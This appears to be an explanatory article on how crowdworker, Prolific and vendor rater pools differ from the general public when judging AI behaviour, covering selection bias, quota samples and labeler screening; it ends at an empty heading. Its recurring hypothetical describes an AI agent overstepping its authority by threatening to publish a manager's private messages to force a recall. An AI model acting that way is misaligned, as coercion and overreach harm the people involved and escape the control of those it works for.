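# Crowdworkers, Vendor Raters and the General Public as Judges of AI Behaviour

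## What would it mean for a rater pool to represent the public?

AI developers and researchers pay large numbers of people to judge how AI systems behave. Some are crowdworkers, who take short tasks through an open online platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Others belong to vendor pools, which data companies recruit, screen and manage for an AI developer. A "rater pool" is any set of people whose ratings of AI behaviour a study or developer collects.

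Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the "human preferences" on which developers train their models come from annotators' judgments. Researchers also report such ratings as findings about what people want from AI. Both uses raise the question of whether the public would have answered the same way.

A study's target population is the group whose views it claims to describe, such as all US adults. A rater pool represents that population on a particular question when a person's chance of being in the pool is unrelated to their answer. The same pool can meet this condition for one question and fall far short of it for another.

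### Where ratings go, and why some depend on the rater

Ratings enter AI work by three routes, the most direct of which is training. Developers build preference datasets, in which people choose between AI responses or score them. Typically a worker reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model towards responses like those the workers preferred. Many of these datasets, as Ziems and colleagues note, assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a single quality score and the gap between two scores sets the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If two groups of raters have opposite tastes, a single score can only reflect the mix of people who did the rating. Peking University hired only 28 annotators for its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the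 company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Ratings are also used to evaluate models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected conversations between 23,404 people in the US and UK and 28 models, and compared the models on five dimensions. The ranking of the models differed between demographic groups, so it depends on who the raters are.

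Finally, researchers use ratings as evidence about what people accept. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to prompts on which the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed parts of the document where they differed. It acknowledged that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias.

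Much of this work concerns value-laden judgments, which depend on what the rater thinks is right or acceptable as well as on facts. For example, careful and honest raters can keep disagreeing about whether an AI agent may threaten someone to stop a fraud, so the share who say yes depends on who the raters are. Where raters come from hardly matters when the task is to spot an arithmetic error, because better raters will converge on the same answer.

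Screening raters for quality can therefore change the judgments they give as well as how carefully they make them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments about what AI agents should and should not disclose, draws on 599 Prolific workers. All were at least 21, fluent in English and educated to degree level, with an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 200 earlier submissions on the platform. These filters are sensible for getting careful work, but they also excluded everyone without a degree from judging how much an agent may reveal about a person.

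### Kinds of sample

Most rater pools are opt-in samples, made up of people who volunteered for a panel or platform and whose chance of selection is unknown. A quota sample is also opt-in, but the organiser fills it so that chosen traits, such as age and sex, match the population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

On open crowd platforms such as MTurk, or in an ordinary Prolific study, a researcher posts a task and eligible workers take it until the places run out. Jerit and Barabas (2023), in *Are Nonprobability Surveys Fit for Purpose?*, class MTurk as a nonprobability source because researchers do not draw its workers from a list of the population. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), an experiment on how language models respond to users' factual errors, cautions that many Prolific workers are experienced annotators for AI evaluation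 and data tasks. Such workers are doubtful stand-ins for people who have never used a chatbot.

Prolific offers a quota sample called "Representative Sample" for US and UK studies. The standard version matches the country's population on age, sex and ethnicity, while other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region. The standard version divides people into 50 subgroups, using five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, and gives each subgroup places in proportion to its share of the population. The oldest bracket is "55+", so people in their late fifties can fill places meant to represent people in their eighties.

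Workers still take those places largely first come, first served. According to Prolific's guidance, researchers may drop the age limits on any places still empty after 48 hours. The company also gives a formula for "sample accuracy", the share of demographic requirements that the participants met, with a worked example that comes out at 96%. This figure doesn't measure how closely the participants' opinions match the country's.

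Prolific acknowledges that everyone in such a sample is a Prolific user, and says it plans to add education and socio-economic status to the matching. The option also allows almost no extra screening, so a team could not have used both the demographic matching and *PrivacyAlign*'s filters.

Data companies supply vendor raters who can do the developer's task to the developer's standard, and these raters need not represent any population. A company could recruit to national quotas if a client asked, but without such a design there is no target population to compare the pool with, even if its ratings are called "human preferences".

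Commercial quota panels come from market research firms, which keep lists of people who have agreed to take surveys. Some firms add "river" respondents, who click through from an online link to a single survey. Software called a router may then steer each person towards a survey they are likely to qualify for. Firms typically set quotas on age, gender and region. Some also take a subsample of a large probability survey and, as Pew Research Center describes, look in their own panel for a close match to each person in it.

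How people came to be in such a panel is often unclear. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollster Langer (2026) recounts asking one firm what it meant by recruitment "by invitation" and learning that it meant a banner advertisement on social media. Routers can also skew samples. In Langer's example, a router sends beer drinkers to a survey about beer, which leaves none in the political survey running at the same time. AAPOR advises against claiming that volunteer panels are representative, a claim that the name of Prolific's product appears to make.

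**Probability panels** recruit people by drawing residential addresses or telephone numbers at random from a database that covers most of the population. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) notes that researchers know the chance of selecting each address, but not the chance that the person living there will join the panel or respond after joining.

Even so, random recruitment helped. Pew checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 measures from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Even the least accurate probability panel had a smaller average error (3.0) than the most accurate opt-in sample (5.0).

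Probability samples are still a better choice than opt-in samples for estimating how many people hold a view. Jerit and Barabas found that probability samples were consistently more accurate in studies comparing the two with government records. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a survey firm that sells both kinds, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that the method of recruitment no longer works as shorthand for accuracy. They have a point about nonresponse, because when nine in ten of the people selected decline, a probability survey relies on statistical adjustment much as an opt-in survey does.

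### Why matching on age and sex is not enough

A quota fixes how many women under 35 are in the sample. It has no effect on which women under 35 turn up.

*Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) compared nine opt-in samples from eight vendors using the same 56 questions. The two least accurate samples were among the best matched to the population on demographics. Estimates for Hispanic respondents missed the benchmarks by 15.1 points on average, and those for Black respondents by 11.3. Including the right proportion of Hispanic people does little to make a sample representative if they differ from Hispanic people in the wider population.

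The errors also varied by subject, as one would expect if how well a pool represents the public depends on the question as well as the pool. The samples' estimates were close to the true figures for holding a driver's licence and for time at the current address. They were far off for volunteering, probably because people who agree to take surveys are also more likely to volunteer.

One opt-in sample did better than all the others and Pew's own probability panel. Its vendor had adjusted for political ideology, political interest and internet use as well as the usual demographics. Kennedy and colleagues suspected that these extra adjustments explained the result but could not isolate their effect. If they were right, the traits worth matching are those most closely related to the opinion under study. For ratings of AI, that suggests matching raters on experience with AI and attitudes towards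 technology, neither of which is in Prolific's quotas.

All of these tests rely on facts that a government has counted. Attitudes usually have no such benchmark, and Pew Research Center had none even for party affiliation or ideology. There is also no official count of how many Americans would accept blackmail by an AI, so any claim that a pool is accurate on that question rests on indirect evidence.

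### The size of the error

Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, sets out a formula for how far a self-selected sample will be off. To a close approximation,

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The bias is the expected gap between the average answer in the sample and the average answer in the population. Each person's answer is y. For a yes/no question about an act by an AI, y is 1 if the person accepts the act and 0 if not, so the average of y is the share who accept it. Each person's chance of taking part is p, and mean(p) is the average of p over the whole population. Cov(p, y) is the covariance of the two, which is the average over everyone of the product of two differences: the person's p minus the average p, and their y minus the average y. It is positive if people who accept the act are more likely to take part than those who don't, negative if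 they are less likely, and zero if there is no difference.

So the bias disappears if everybody has the same chance of taking part, or if that chance is unrelated to the answer. Sample size does not affect it. Ten thousand workers recruited in the same skewed way give the same wrong answer as one thousand, with a smaller margin of error. But mean(p) does matter, because a given covariance causes more bias when few people take part.

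Bethlehem compares a probability survey with a 60% response rate to a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in. The largest bias possible under the formula is about 0.8 standard deviations of the answer in the probability survey and about 8.6 in the web survey. On a yes/no question where a quarter of people say yes, 8.6 standard deviations is far more than 100 percentage points, so the formula puts no useful limit on the error when participation is that low. A Prolific study of 1,000 people includes a much smaller share of US adults than the web survey did of Dutch adults.

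The bias in a given study may still be small, because its size depends on whether p and y move together. For AI, there is some reason to think they do. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of ten projects that gathered public views on AI, reports that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. This optimism went with more support for AI model behaviour in general.

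An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises and how much of it weighting can remove. Suppose half the public uses AI often, and that 30% of these frequent users and 20% of everyone else find a certain act by an AI acceptable. The true figure for the whole public is then 25%. Frequent users make up 80% of the rater pool. Raters in each group are also 5 points more likely to accept the act than that group as a whole, perhaps because people who sign up to rate AI tend to like it.

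| | Share of public | Accept the act (public) | Share of pool | Accept the act (pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent AI users | 50% | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | **25%** | 100% | **33%** |

The raw pool figure is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 25 = 33%, which is 8 points too high. The formula gives the same bias. If the public is 100,000 people and the pool is 1,000, mean(p) is 0.01. The pool contains 330 people who accept the act, so the average of p × y over the public is 0.0033. Subtracting mean(p) times the average of y, or 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, leaves a covariance of 0.0008. Dividing this by mean(p) gives a bias of 0.08, or 8 points.

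The usual remedy is post-stratification, which weights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Here each frequent user in the pool would count as 0.625 of a person and each other rater as 2.5 people. The estimate would become 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 25 = 30%. This removes the 3 points that came from having too many frequent users. The other 5 points remain because they come from who joined within each group, which weighting on AI use doesn't change.

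A small difference in joining rates is enough to produce those 5 points. Among frequent users in the example, about 1.9% of those who accept the act join the pool, compared with about 1.5% of those who reject it, a difference no one running the study would notice. Weighting on further traits could shrink the remaining error if the traits correlate with the opinion and someone has measured them in both the public and the pool.

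### Tolerance level and overreach penalty

The discussion so far concerns the tolerance level, which is the share of people who find a given act by an AI acceptable. Many studies are instead designed to measure how much people mind when an AI goes too far. An AI agent overreaches when it acts beyond the authority it was given, whether or not the action is coercive. Coercive means are threats, force, blackmail or removal of choice used to bring about a result. The overreach penalty is the fall in approval when an AI pursues the same goal by overreaching or coercive means instead of permitted ones.

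A rater pool can match the public in how much a behaviour lowers approval but differ in how many people approve of it. In a hypothetical story, an AI agent discovers that a manager is hiding a safety defect. In one version, it reports the defect to the people it works for. In the other, it threatens to publish the manager's private messages unless the company recalls the product. Suppose approval falls from 80% for the report to 30% for the threat in a crowd pool, and from 65% to 15% among the public. The drop is 50 points in both, so a researcher testing whether blackmail lowers approval of an AI would reach the same conclusion from either. But a researcher who used the crowd pool to estimate how many people accept the blackmail would report twice the true figure.

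The bias formula shows when this can happen. For the penalty, y is each person's approval of the permitted version minus their approval of the coercive one. If people who join the pool are warmer towards AI by the same amount in both versions, the extra warmth cancels in the subtraction, so the penalty is exactly right even though each tolerance level is off by 15 points.

The cancelling fails if joiners also react differently to the coercion. For instance, frequent users might be less alarmed by an agent that oversteps, in which case the pool would also understate the penalty. Jerit and Barabas make the same distinction for survey experiments generally. An effect that is the same for everyone will show up in any group of subjects. If the effect varies with some trait, the sample has to include people who differ on that trait, and the analysis has to account for it. They think opt-in samples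 can be useful for estimating effects but are considerably less suited to measuring how common an attitude is.

However, the two quantities are not fully independent, and a penalty is hard to interpret without the two approval figures behind it. A sample in which only 40% approve of the permitted version cannot show a 50-point penalty. In the example, both samples showed the same penalty in points, but the first lost five-eighths of its initial approval and the second more than three-quarters, so the second reacted more strongly in proportional terms.

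## How do MTurk and Prolific workers differ from the general public?

American workers on MTurk and Prolific are more liberal than the general public and more likely to have a degree. They are also much younger, unless the researcher sets age quotas. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of the electorate. Researchers have documented MTurk more fully than Prolific, but much of that work is over ten years old and both pools have changed since.

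### MTurk in its first decade

For *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) surveyed 551 MTurk workers in February and March 2010, paying each 50 cents for about ten minutes. The workers often resembled the US population more closely than the students and other convenience samples in published experiments did, but less closely than a high-quality internet panel or a national probability sample. The field's usual standard was low, since more than half of the experimental articles with US subjects in three leading journals had relied on convenience samples.

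Three years later, in June 2013, Levay, Freese and Druckman ran a much more detailed comparison, reported in *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* (2016). They posted questions from the 2012 ANES on MTurk as a "National Public Opinion Survey" and paid $2.50 for a complete set of answers. About 2,000 workers finished it. The comparison group was the 3,860 people who had taken the ANES online. They belonged to a probability panel whose operator offered a laptop and free internet to households without them. Both groups answered on a screen, so the presence of an interviewer can't explain any difference between them.

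| | MTurk, 2013 | ANES web sample, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 45% | 29.5% |
| Average household income | $54,257 | $63,565 |
| White | 71.8% | 70.5% |
| Black | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Hispanic and not identifying as white | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheist or agnostic | over 40% | 10% |
| Attends religious services | 29.4% | 54.9% |
| Democrat | 46.1% | 36.1% |
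| Republican | 14.6% | 29.4% |
| Slightly to extremely liberal | 58.4% | 26.8% |

The averages don't show how few workers came from some large parts of the population. Retired people were 1.5% of the MTurk sample and 21% of the ANES sample. People with no education beyond high school were 11% of the MTurk sample and 40% of the ANES sample. Commercial samples also underrepresent this less-educated group, though by less. It made up an average of 21% of the ten online samples that Pew Research Center compared in 2016, about half its national share.

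The workers' household incomes were about $11,000 a year lower than those of ANES respondents of the same age, sex and race. This gap was bigger than the one before adjusting for those traits, so the workers' youth alone does not explain their lower incomes. But about 21% of the workers had contacted an elected official in the past year, compared with 23% of ANES respondents, and similar shares of both groups had done community work.

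*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of MTurk with Lucid and Prime Panels, two services that pool respondents from many market research panels. In those comparisons, respondents from both services resembled the national population more closely than MTurk workers did. Prime Panels respondents had also seen fewer of the questionnaires that researchers commonly use.

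### How much do basic traits explain?

A gap in opinion between workers and the public is easier to correct for if it comes from traits that researchers can measure. Levay and colleagues used regression to test this. In effect, they compared workers with ANES respondents who matched them on age, sex, race, income, education, ideology, party, whether they had ever married, and whether they were atheist or agnostic, then checked how much of each gap remained.

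Little of the gap between workers and ANES respondents usually remained after the controls. Among workers, 82% supported adoption by gay and lesbian couples, compared with 62% of ANES respondents, and the controls cut this gap of about 21 points to 3. On a seven-point scale about government and private health insurance, the gap fell from 1 point to about a quarter of a point. The death penalty was an exception. It was supported by 54% of workers and 75% of ANES respondents, and the controls still left a gap of 9 points. This is perhaps the survey question closest to the issue of when coercion is justified.

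Workers still differed detectably on 25 of 39 political attitudes and behaviours, mostly by small amounts. Levay and colleagues concluded that workers do not appear to differ from the public in fundamental ways that cannot be measured. They advised researchers to record the nine traits and adjust for them, but warned that adjustment would not always work and that MTurk is no substitute for a population sample.

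That conclusion is reasonable for the survey's questions. Ideology and party strongly predict what Americans think about health insurance or gay marriage, so controlling for them was likely to remove much of the gap. There is less reason to expect this on a question where the parties have no settled positions, such as whether an AI agent may threaten someone to prevent a fraud. Answers to that question could depend on a trait the survey didn't cover, such as experience with AI.

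Another claim is that MTurk liberals hold more typically liberal values than liberals elsewhere. The 2013 data support this in one sense. Among workers who placed themselves on the liberal side of the scale, 64% chose "liberal" or "extremely liberal" rather than "slightly liberal", compared with 53% in the ANES. A study that treats all liberals as one group will therefore tend to find MTurk liberals more liberal.

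It is less clear that MTurk workers differ from people who describe their politics in the same way. With ideology, party and the other traits held constant, workers still wanted more government spending than ANES respondents, but they were no more supportive of abortion rights and less supportive of environmental regulation. These results are averages over liberals, moderates and conservatives, so they could hide differences within any one group. But they make it unlikely that MTurk workers are consistently much further left than their stated politics suggest.

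### Prolific's standard pool and its quota sample

Prolific has its own participants, so figures for MTurk don't automatically apply to it. When it started in 2014, it recruited through social media, flyers on university campuses and a paid refer-a-friend scheme. Most people now hear of it by word of mouth, according to *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women*, a study that used Prolific samples. Recruiting this way could easily favour graduates and their friends.

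A platform's pool can also change quickly, so its makeup one year may not match its makeup the next. Cohen and colleagues describe how a blogger with an audience of mostly young women promoted Prolific in July 2021 as a way to make money, which distorted the pool's demographics. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) report that an influx of new workers to MTurk in March 2020 made samples less attentive but more representative of the US population.

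Prolific studies that don't set age quotas recruit mostly young adults. To study ageing, Cohen and colleagues asked for fixed numbers of people in each age bracket. Their sample of 202 Americans, from April 2021, therefore differs from both Prolific's standard pool and its quota sample, but it helps separate the effect of age from the effect of being on Prolific.

The study compared this Prolific sample, and a sample of 175 MTurk workers, with the 2020 ANES, holding education constant and estimating the difference at age 48. Workers on both platforms were more liberal than the ANES respondents and more likely to be Democrats, so youth and education don't fully account for crowdworkers' political lean. The study found no political difference between Prolific and MTurk workers, although samples this small would reveal only a large one. The market research panels in the study also leaned Democratic,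 but did not reliably differ from the ANES in ideology.

Crowdworkers' younger age adds to their liberal lean. On Prolific, each extra year of age was associated with a shift of 0.03 points towards the conservative end of the seven-point scale. At that rate, a sample 16 years younger than the public, like the 2013 MTurk sample, would be about half a point too liberal because of its age alone. Matching the public on age, as Prolific's quota sample does, should remove roughly this part of the error and leave the rest.

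The quota sample also matches on race, at least in broad categories. Prolific's pool was already more racially diverse than MTurk's, according to earlier work cited in *Prosociality and health*. Prolific does not match on education, however, and 62% of Cohen and colleagues' sample had at least a bachelor's degree despite the even spread of ages. The loneliness study asked Prolific for British adults who matched the national population on age and gender. Of the 498 who responded, 289 (58%) had a degree.

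### Nine samples, one questionnaire

In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 13,053 people from nine opt-in sources. This avoided most of the difficulty of comparing platforms across studies that asked different questions in different years.

The surveys ran from June 2022 to November 2023, according to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website. The detailed results given here also come from that summary. Prolific and Connect, a platform run by the company CloudResearch with its own participants, each supplied two samples, one with demographic quotas and one without. The others came from Lucid, the survey panel Forthright, ordinary or "open" MTurk, MTurk with CloudResearch's quality filters, and a source called CRSTAL.

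To measure representativeness, the researchers added up the absolute differences between each sample and the 2020 ANES on a set of demographic and attitude questions. A lower total means a closer match. This is a sensible summary, but the benchmark was two or three years old when people took the survey, so some of the measured error on a fast-moving issue could be real change in public opinion.

They also measured response validity, which is how attentively and honestly people answered and how much effort they made. Their index drew on seven attention checks, a task that required effort, a question about honesty, and signs of rushing or quitting. An attention check is a question with an obvious right answer. For instance, Cohen and colleagues had people pick out the picture of a cat from three images.

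| Sample | Match with the ANES | Response validity |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Among the two closest | Low |
| Forthright | Among the two closest | Middle |
| Prolific, with and without quotas | Less close | High |
| Connect, with and without quotas | Less close | High |
| MTurk with CloudResearch filters | Less close | Middle |
| Open MTurk | Poor | Low |

Lucid and Forthright were closest to the ANES on both demographics and attitudes. This is better than earlier tests of opt-in samples would suggest, because in those tests a good demographic match was a poor guide to accuracy. Prolific's sample was further from the ANES than these two, despite its quotas.

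All nine samples did worse on Republicans' attitudes, especially on gun control. One version of Prolific's quota sample matches on political affiliation, but this would not fix the problem, because a quota doesn't control which Republicans sign up.

Some of the recorded demographics may also be false. In national data, Black Americans lean towards the Democrats and men were more likely than women to support Donald Trump, but these patterns appeared only in the more representative samples. Some people in the less representative samples may have misreported who they were, perhaps to qualify for more studies, or the Black people and men on those platforms may really be unusual.

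Open MTurk performed badly on nearly everything, and the paper advises against using it. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer's *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) likewise found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than those on MTurk to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. Amazon mainly screens workers by how often requesters have rejected their past submissions, but academics normally pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers can keep a good record. Cohen and colleagues also cite reports of a sharp rise in poor responses on MTurk from mid-2018, so the workers of 2013 are a poor guide to how carefully people on open MTurk answer now.

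### Why the most representative samples were less careful

Stagnaro and colleagues found that samples with demographic quotas were generally more representative but often had lower response validity. Careless answers can bias results as well as add noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the public accept a certain threat by an AI. If one in five people in a perfectly representative sample picks yes or no at random, the study will find 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18% acceptance, nearly double the true rate. The overreach penalty would also shrink by a fifth, because people who aren't reading give the same mix of answers whether the AI reports a problem or threatens someone over it.

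But quotas don't necessarily make respondents careless. Prolific and Connect each supplied one sample with quotas and one without, and all four were in the top group for response validity. The more likely cause of the carelessness is the kind of person each source reaches and how they take part. About 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a phone, compared with under 10% elsewhere, and the researchers suggest this as a reason for the weaker answers. Sources that reach people on their phones may also recruit more people who would never do surveys on a computer.

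Phones are probably not the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues allowed only desktop and laptop computers, and people from market research panels still scored lower than crowdworkers on vocabulary, memory, processing speed and sustained attention. The researchers could not tell whether the panel members were less motivated or less skilled. If skill explains part of the gap, selecting only the most careful respondents will also select people with unusually high cognitive ability, who may judge AI differently.

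In the nine-sample study, frequent survey-takers gave better answers and were concentrated in the less representative samples. In a study of AI, frequent survey-takers are also the participants most likely to have rated chatbots before.

Some people also drop out before finishing a survey. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that when the same survey was run on four platforms in February 2024, about 2% of participants dropped out on Prolific and 74% on Pollfish. When dropout is as high as it was on Pollfish, the people who finish could differ a great deal from those who began, even if the platform invited a good cross-section.

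Two simple attention checks at the start of the survey improved data quality without making the samples noticeably less representative. Excluding people who failed raised the average score on Stagnaro and colleagues' validity index from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the least careful samples. Requiring people to pass more checks carried a greater risk of making a sample less representative. Lucid, one of the two most representative sources, was the most sensitive to stricter filtering, according to the summary on Giglietto's website.

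## Who works in the vendor pools that train AI models, and how are they chosen?

Vendor raters tend to have degrees, and some were chosen partly because they agreed with the developer's staff about what is offensive. Little else is known about them. The best-documented team is the one OpenAI hired for a model it described in 2022. Two surveys of US vendor workers have appeared since, one funded by a company that sells annotation and the other run with help from a union that organises annotators.

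### OpenAI's InstructGPT team

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote example answers, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and carried out the main evaluations of the finished model. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time. This account dates from 2022 and can't be assumed to describe how OpenAI hires today.

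OpenAI sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. Fourteen of them were under 35 and none was over 64. Seventeen had at least an undergraduate degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%, or about three people. The published results don't cover politics or religion. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' public documents, repeats several of these percentages as a description of the whole team, although less than half of the team replied.

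To get the job, candidates took a screening test with four parts:

1. They flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses. OpenAI's researchers had labelled the same set themselves, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text.
2. They ranked several responses to users' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
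3. They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to help cover a wide range of areas.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These cutoffs were flexible, and the final choice was a matter of judgment.

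Agreement with the researchers partly measures skill, since a careless reader will miss an obvious slur, but it also measures shared values. In a hypothetical flagging test of 100 items, any careful reader would agree on 60, and the other 40 would depend on what a person finds offensive. A careful candidate whose views differ from the researchers' might match them on all 60 clear items but only 10 of the disputed ones, and would fail a 75% cutoff with a score of 70%. A less careful candidate who shares their views might match them on 54 clear items and 32 disputed ones, and would pass with 86%.

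In terms of the bias formula, the test makes a person's chance of joining the pool depend on their opinions, which could skew value-laden ratings such as whether a response about a political dispute is acceptable. OpenAI used the test for a sensible reason, to find raters who would notice harm to different groups of people. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their method aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

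### Why the held-out check says little about the public

OpenAI hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors without giving them a screening test, and they produced no training data. These "held-out" labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the main team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the main team. This is some evidence that the screening didn't select labelers with unusual preferences, at least on ordinary prompts.

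But few of those prompts were about values. Labelers tagged only about 1% of the prompts in the ranking data as asking for a moral judgment. GPT-3 also missed the instruction altogether more often than InstructGPT did, a failure that people would mark down whatever their politics. Two groups can agree that one model is much more useful than another and still disagree about when an AI may threaten someone.

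The held-out labelers also came from the same labour market as the main team. Whatever leads people to take online annotation work in English influenced who joined both groups. Any opinion associated with it would therefore be overrepresented in both, and agreement between the groups can't reveal an error they share. Ouyang and colleagues called the check preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

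Anthropic selected its early raters differently. According to Chalkidis, the company mainly recruited US workers with MTurk's "Master" status, a platform qualification rather than a degree, and kept those who did the most work. It didn't filter them by agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This avoids selecting directly for the researchers' opinions, but gives more weight to people with time to do many tasks. The group was 68% white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

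### Two surveys of US vendor workers

The larger of the two recent surveys appears in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). The consultancy Oxford Economics ran the survey and wrote the report. Scale AI funded it, advised on the questions and hosts the report on its website. In October 2025, a random sample of US annotators on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, received the questionnaire by email. Oxford Economics removed contradictory, careless and incomplete responses, which left 914 people. It doesn't report how many received the email, so the response rate is unknown.

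*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two groups tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

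| | InstructGPT team | Outlier annotators | Union and TechEquity survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 | 914 | 160 |
| Where they lived or came from | Several countries | US | US |
| Women | 44% | 58% | 52% |
| White | 32% | About two-thirds | 80% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 31% | Not published |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 89% | 84% | Not published |
| Party or ideology | Not published | Not published | Not published |

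The Outlier annotators were about twice as likely as US workers to have a bachelor's degree. Only 7% had stopped at high school, while 40% of the 2012 ANES sample had no education beyond it. The annotators were closer to the workforce in age, with 65% under about 45 compared with 57% of all US workers. But the pool has very few older people compared with the public, as just 3% of the annotators were retired and 2% were 65 or over.

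The two surveys give very different impressions of what these workers think of AI, but neither included the other's questions, and a person could hold all of the views reported. Nearly 70% of the Outlier respondents agreed that a passion for or interest in the AI industry had drawn them to the job, and half hoped to work in AI, computer science or software development within ten years. In the union survey, 74% were concerned about AI spreading disinformation and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's jobs.

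How each survey found its respondents probably also explains part of the contrast. Workers with a grievance have more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire. People who did badly on Outlier may have left before the email arrived, or ignored it. Random selection helps the Outlier survey describe that platform, but it can't correct for who chose to reply, and Outlier is only one vendor.

The union survey also covered a wider range of jobs, including search raters, content writers and internet safety evaluators, and some respondents worked on MTurk or Prolific. It is more useful for showing who might be left out if vendor workers are described as well-qualified professionals earning extra money. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour, a quarter relied on public assistance, and 34% had a disability. Several interviewees had chosen the work because illness or caring for family kept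 them from other jobs.

### The move towards specialists

AI companies now spend heavily on people with professional credentials. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", traces this to chatbots trained on ordinary chat ratings, which became good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

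Mercor, a recruitment company that moved into this business, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video and assesses their answers, pace, enunciation and filler words. This test could favour confident native speakers over equally knowledgeable people who hesitate.

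Many of those hired have lost other work. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do* (Tangermann, 2026) relays *Wall Street Journal* interviews with Mercor contractors, including a car journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles. Mercor caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

Hiring by credential should make a pool more educated and older, since advanced degrees and careers take time, but the available figures fit this only loosely. About 41% of the Outlier annotators had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 7 of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey (37%). Outlier's annotators were much older than InstructGPT's, and among those with another job or business, 48% were mid-career and 32% held senior posts. But the InstructGPT sample is small and drawn from several countries, so the difference can't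 be read as a trend. Outlier also isn't purely a specialist pool, so Mercor's own age and education figures would be a better test.

Specialists also judge work outside their field. More than half of the Outlier annotators had contributed most to language, creative writing or "generalist" projects. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited experts in areas of biology, then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. One Mercor contractor in 凤凰网's feature, a former journalist and content marketer, assessed chatbot conversations for things like tone on her second project.

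This matters for value-laden judgments because expertise settles only part of them. A lawyer is better placed than most people to say whether a threat by an AI agent would count as extortion, but a law degree doesn't make someone's opinion more representative on whether the agent should make the threat to stop a fraud. A worker's criteria can also spread their opinion further than a rating does, because a developer can use the criteria to score thousands of responses.

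### What developers disclose

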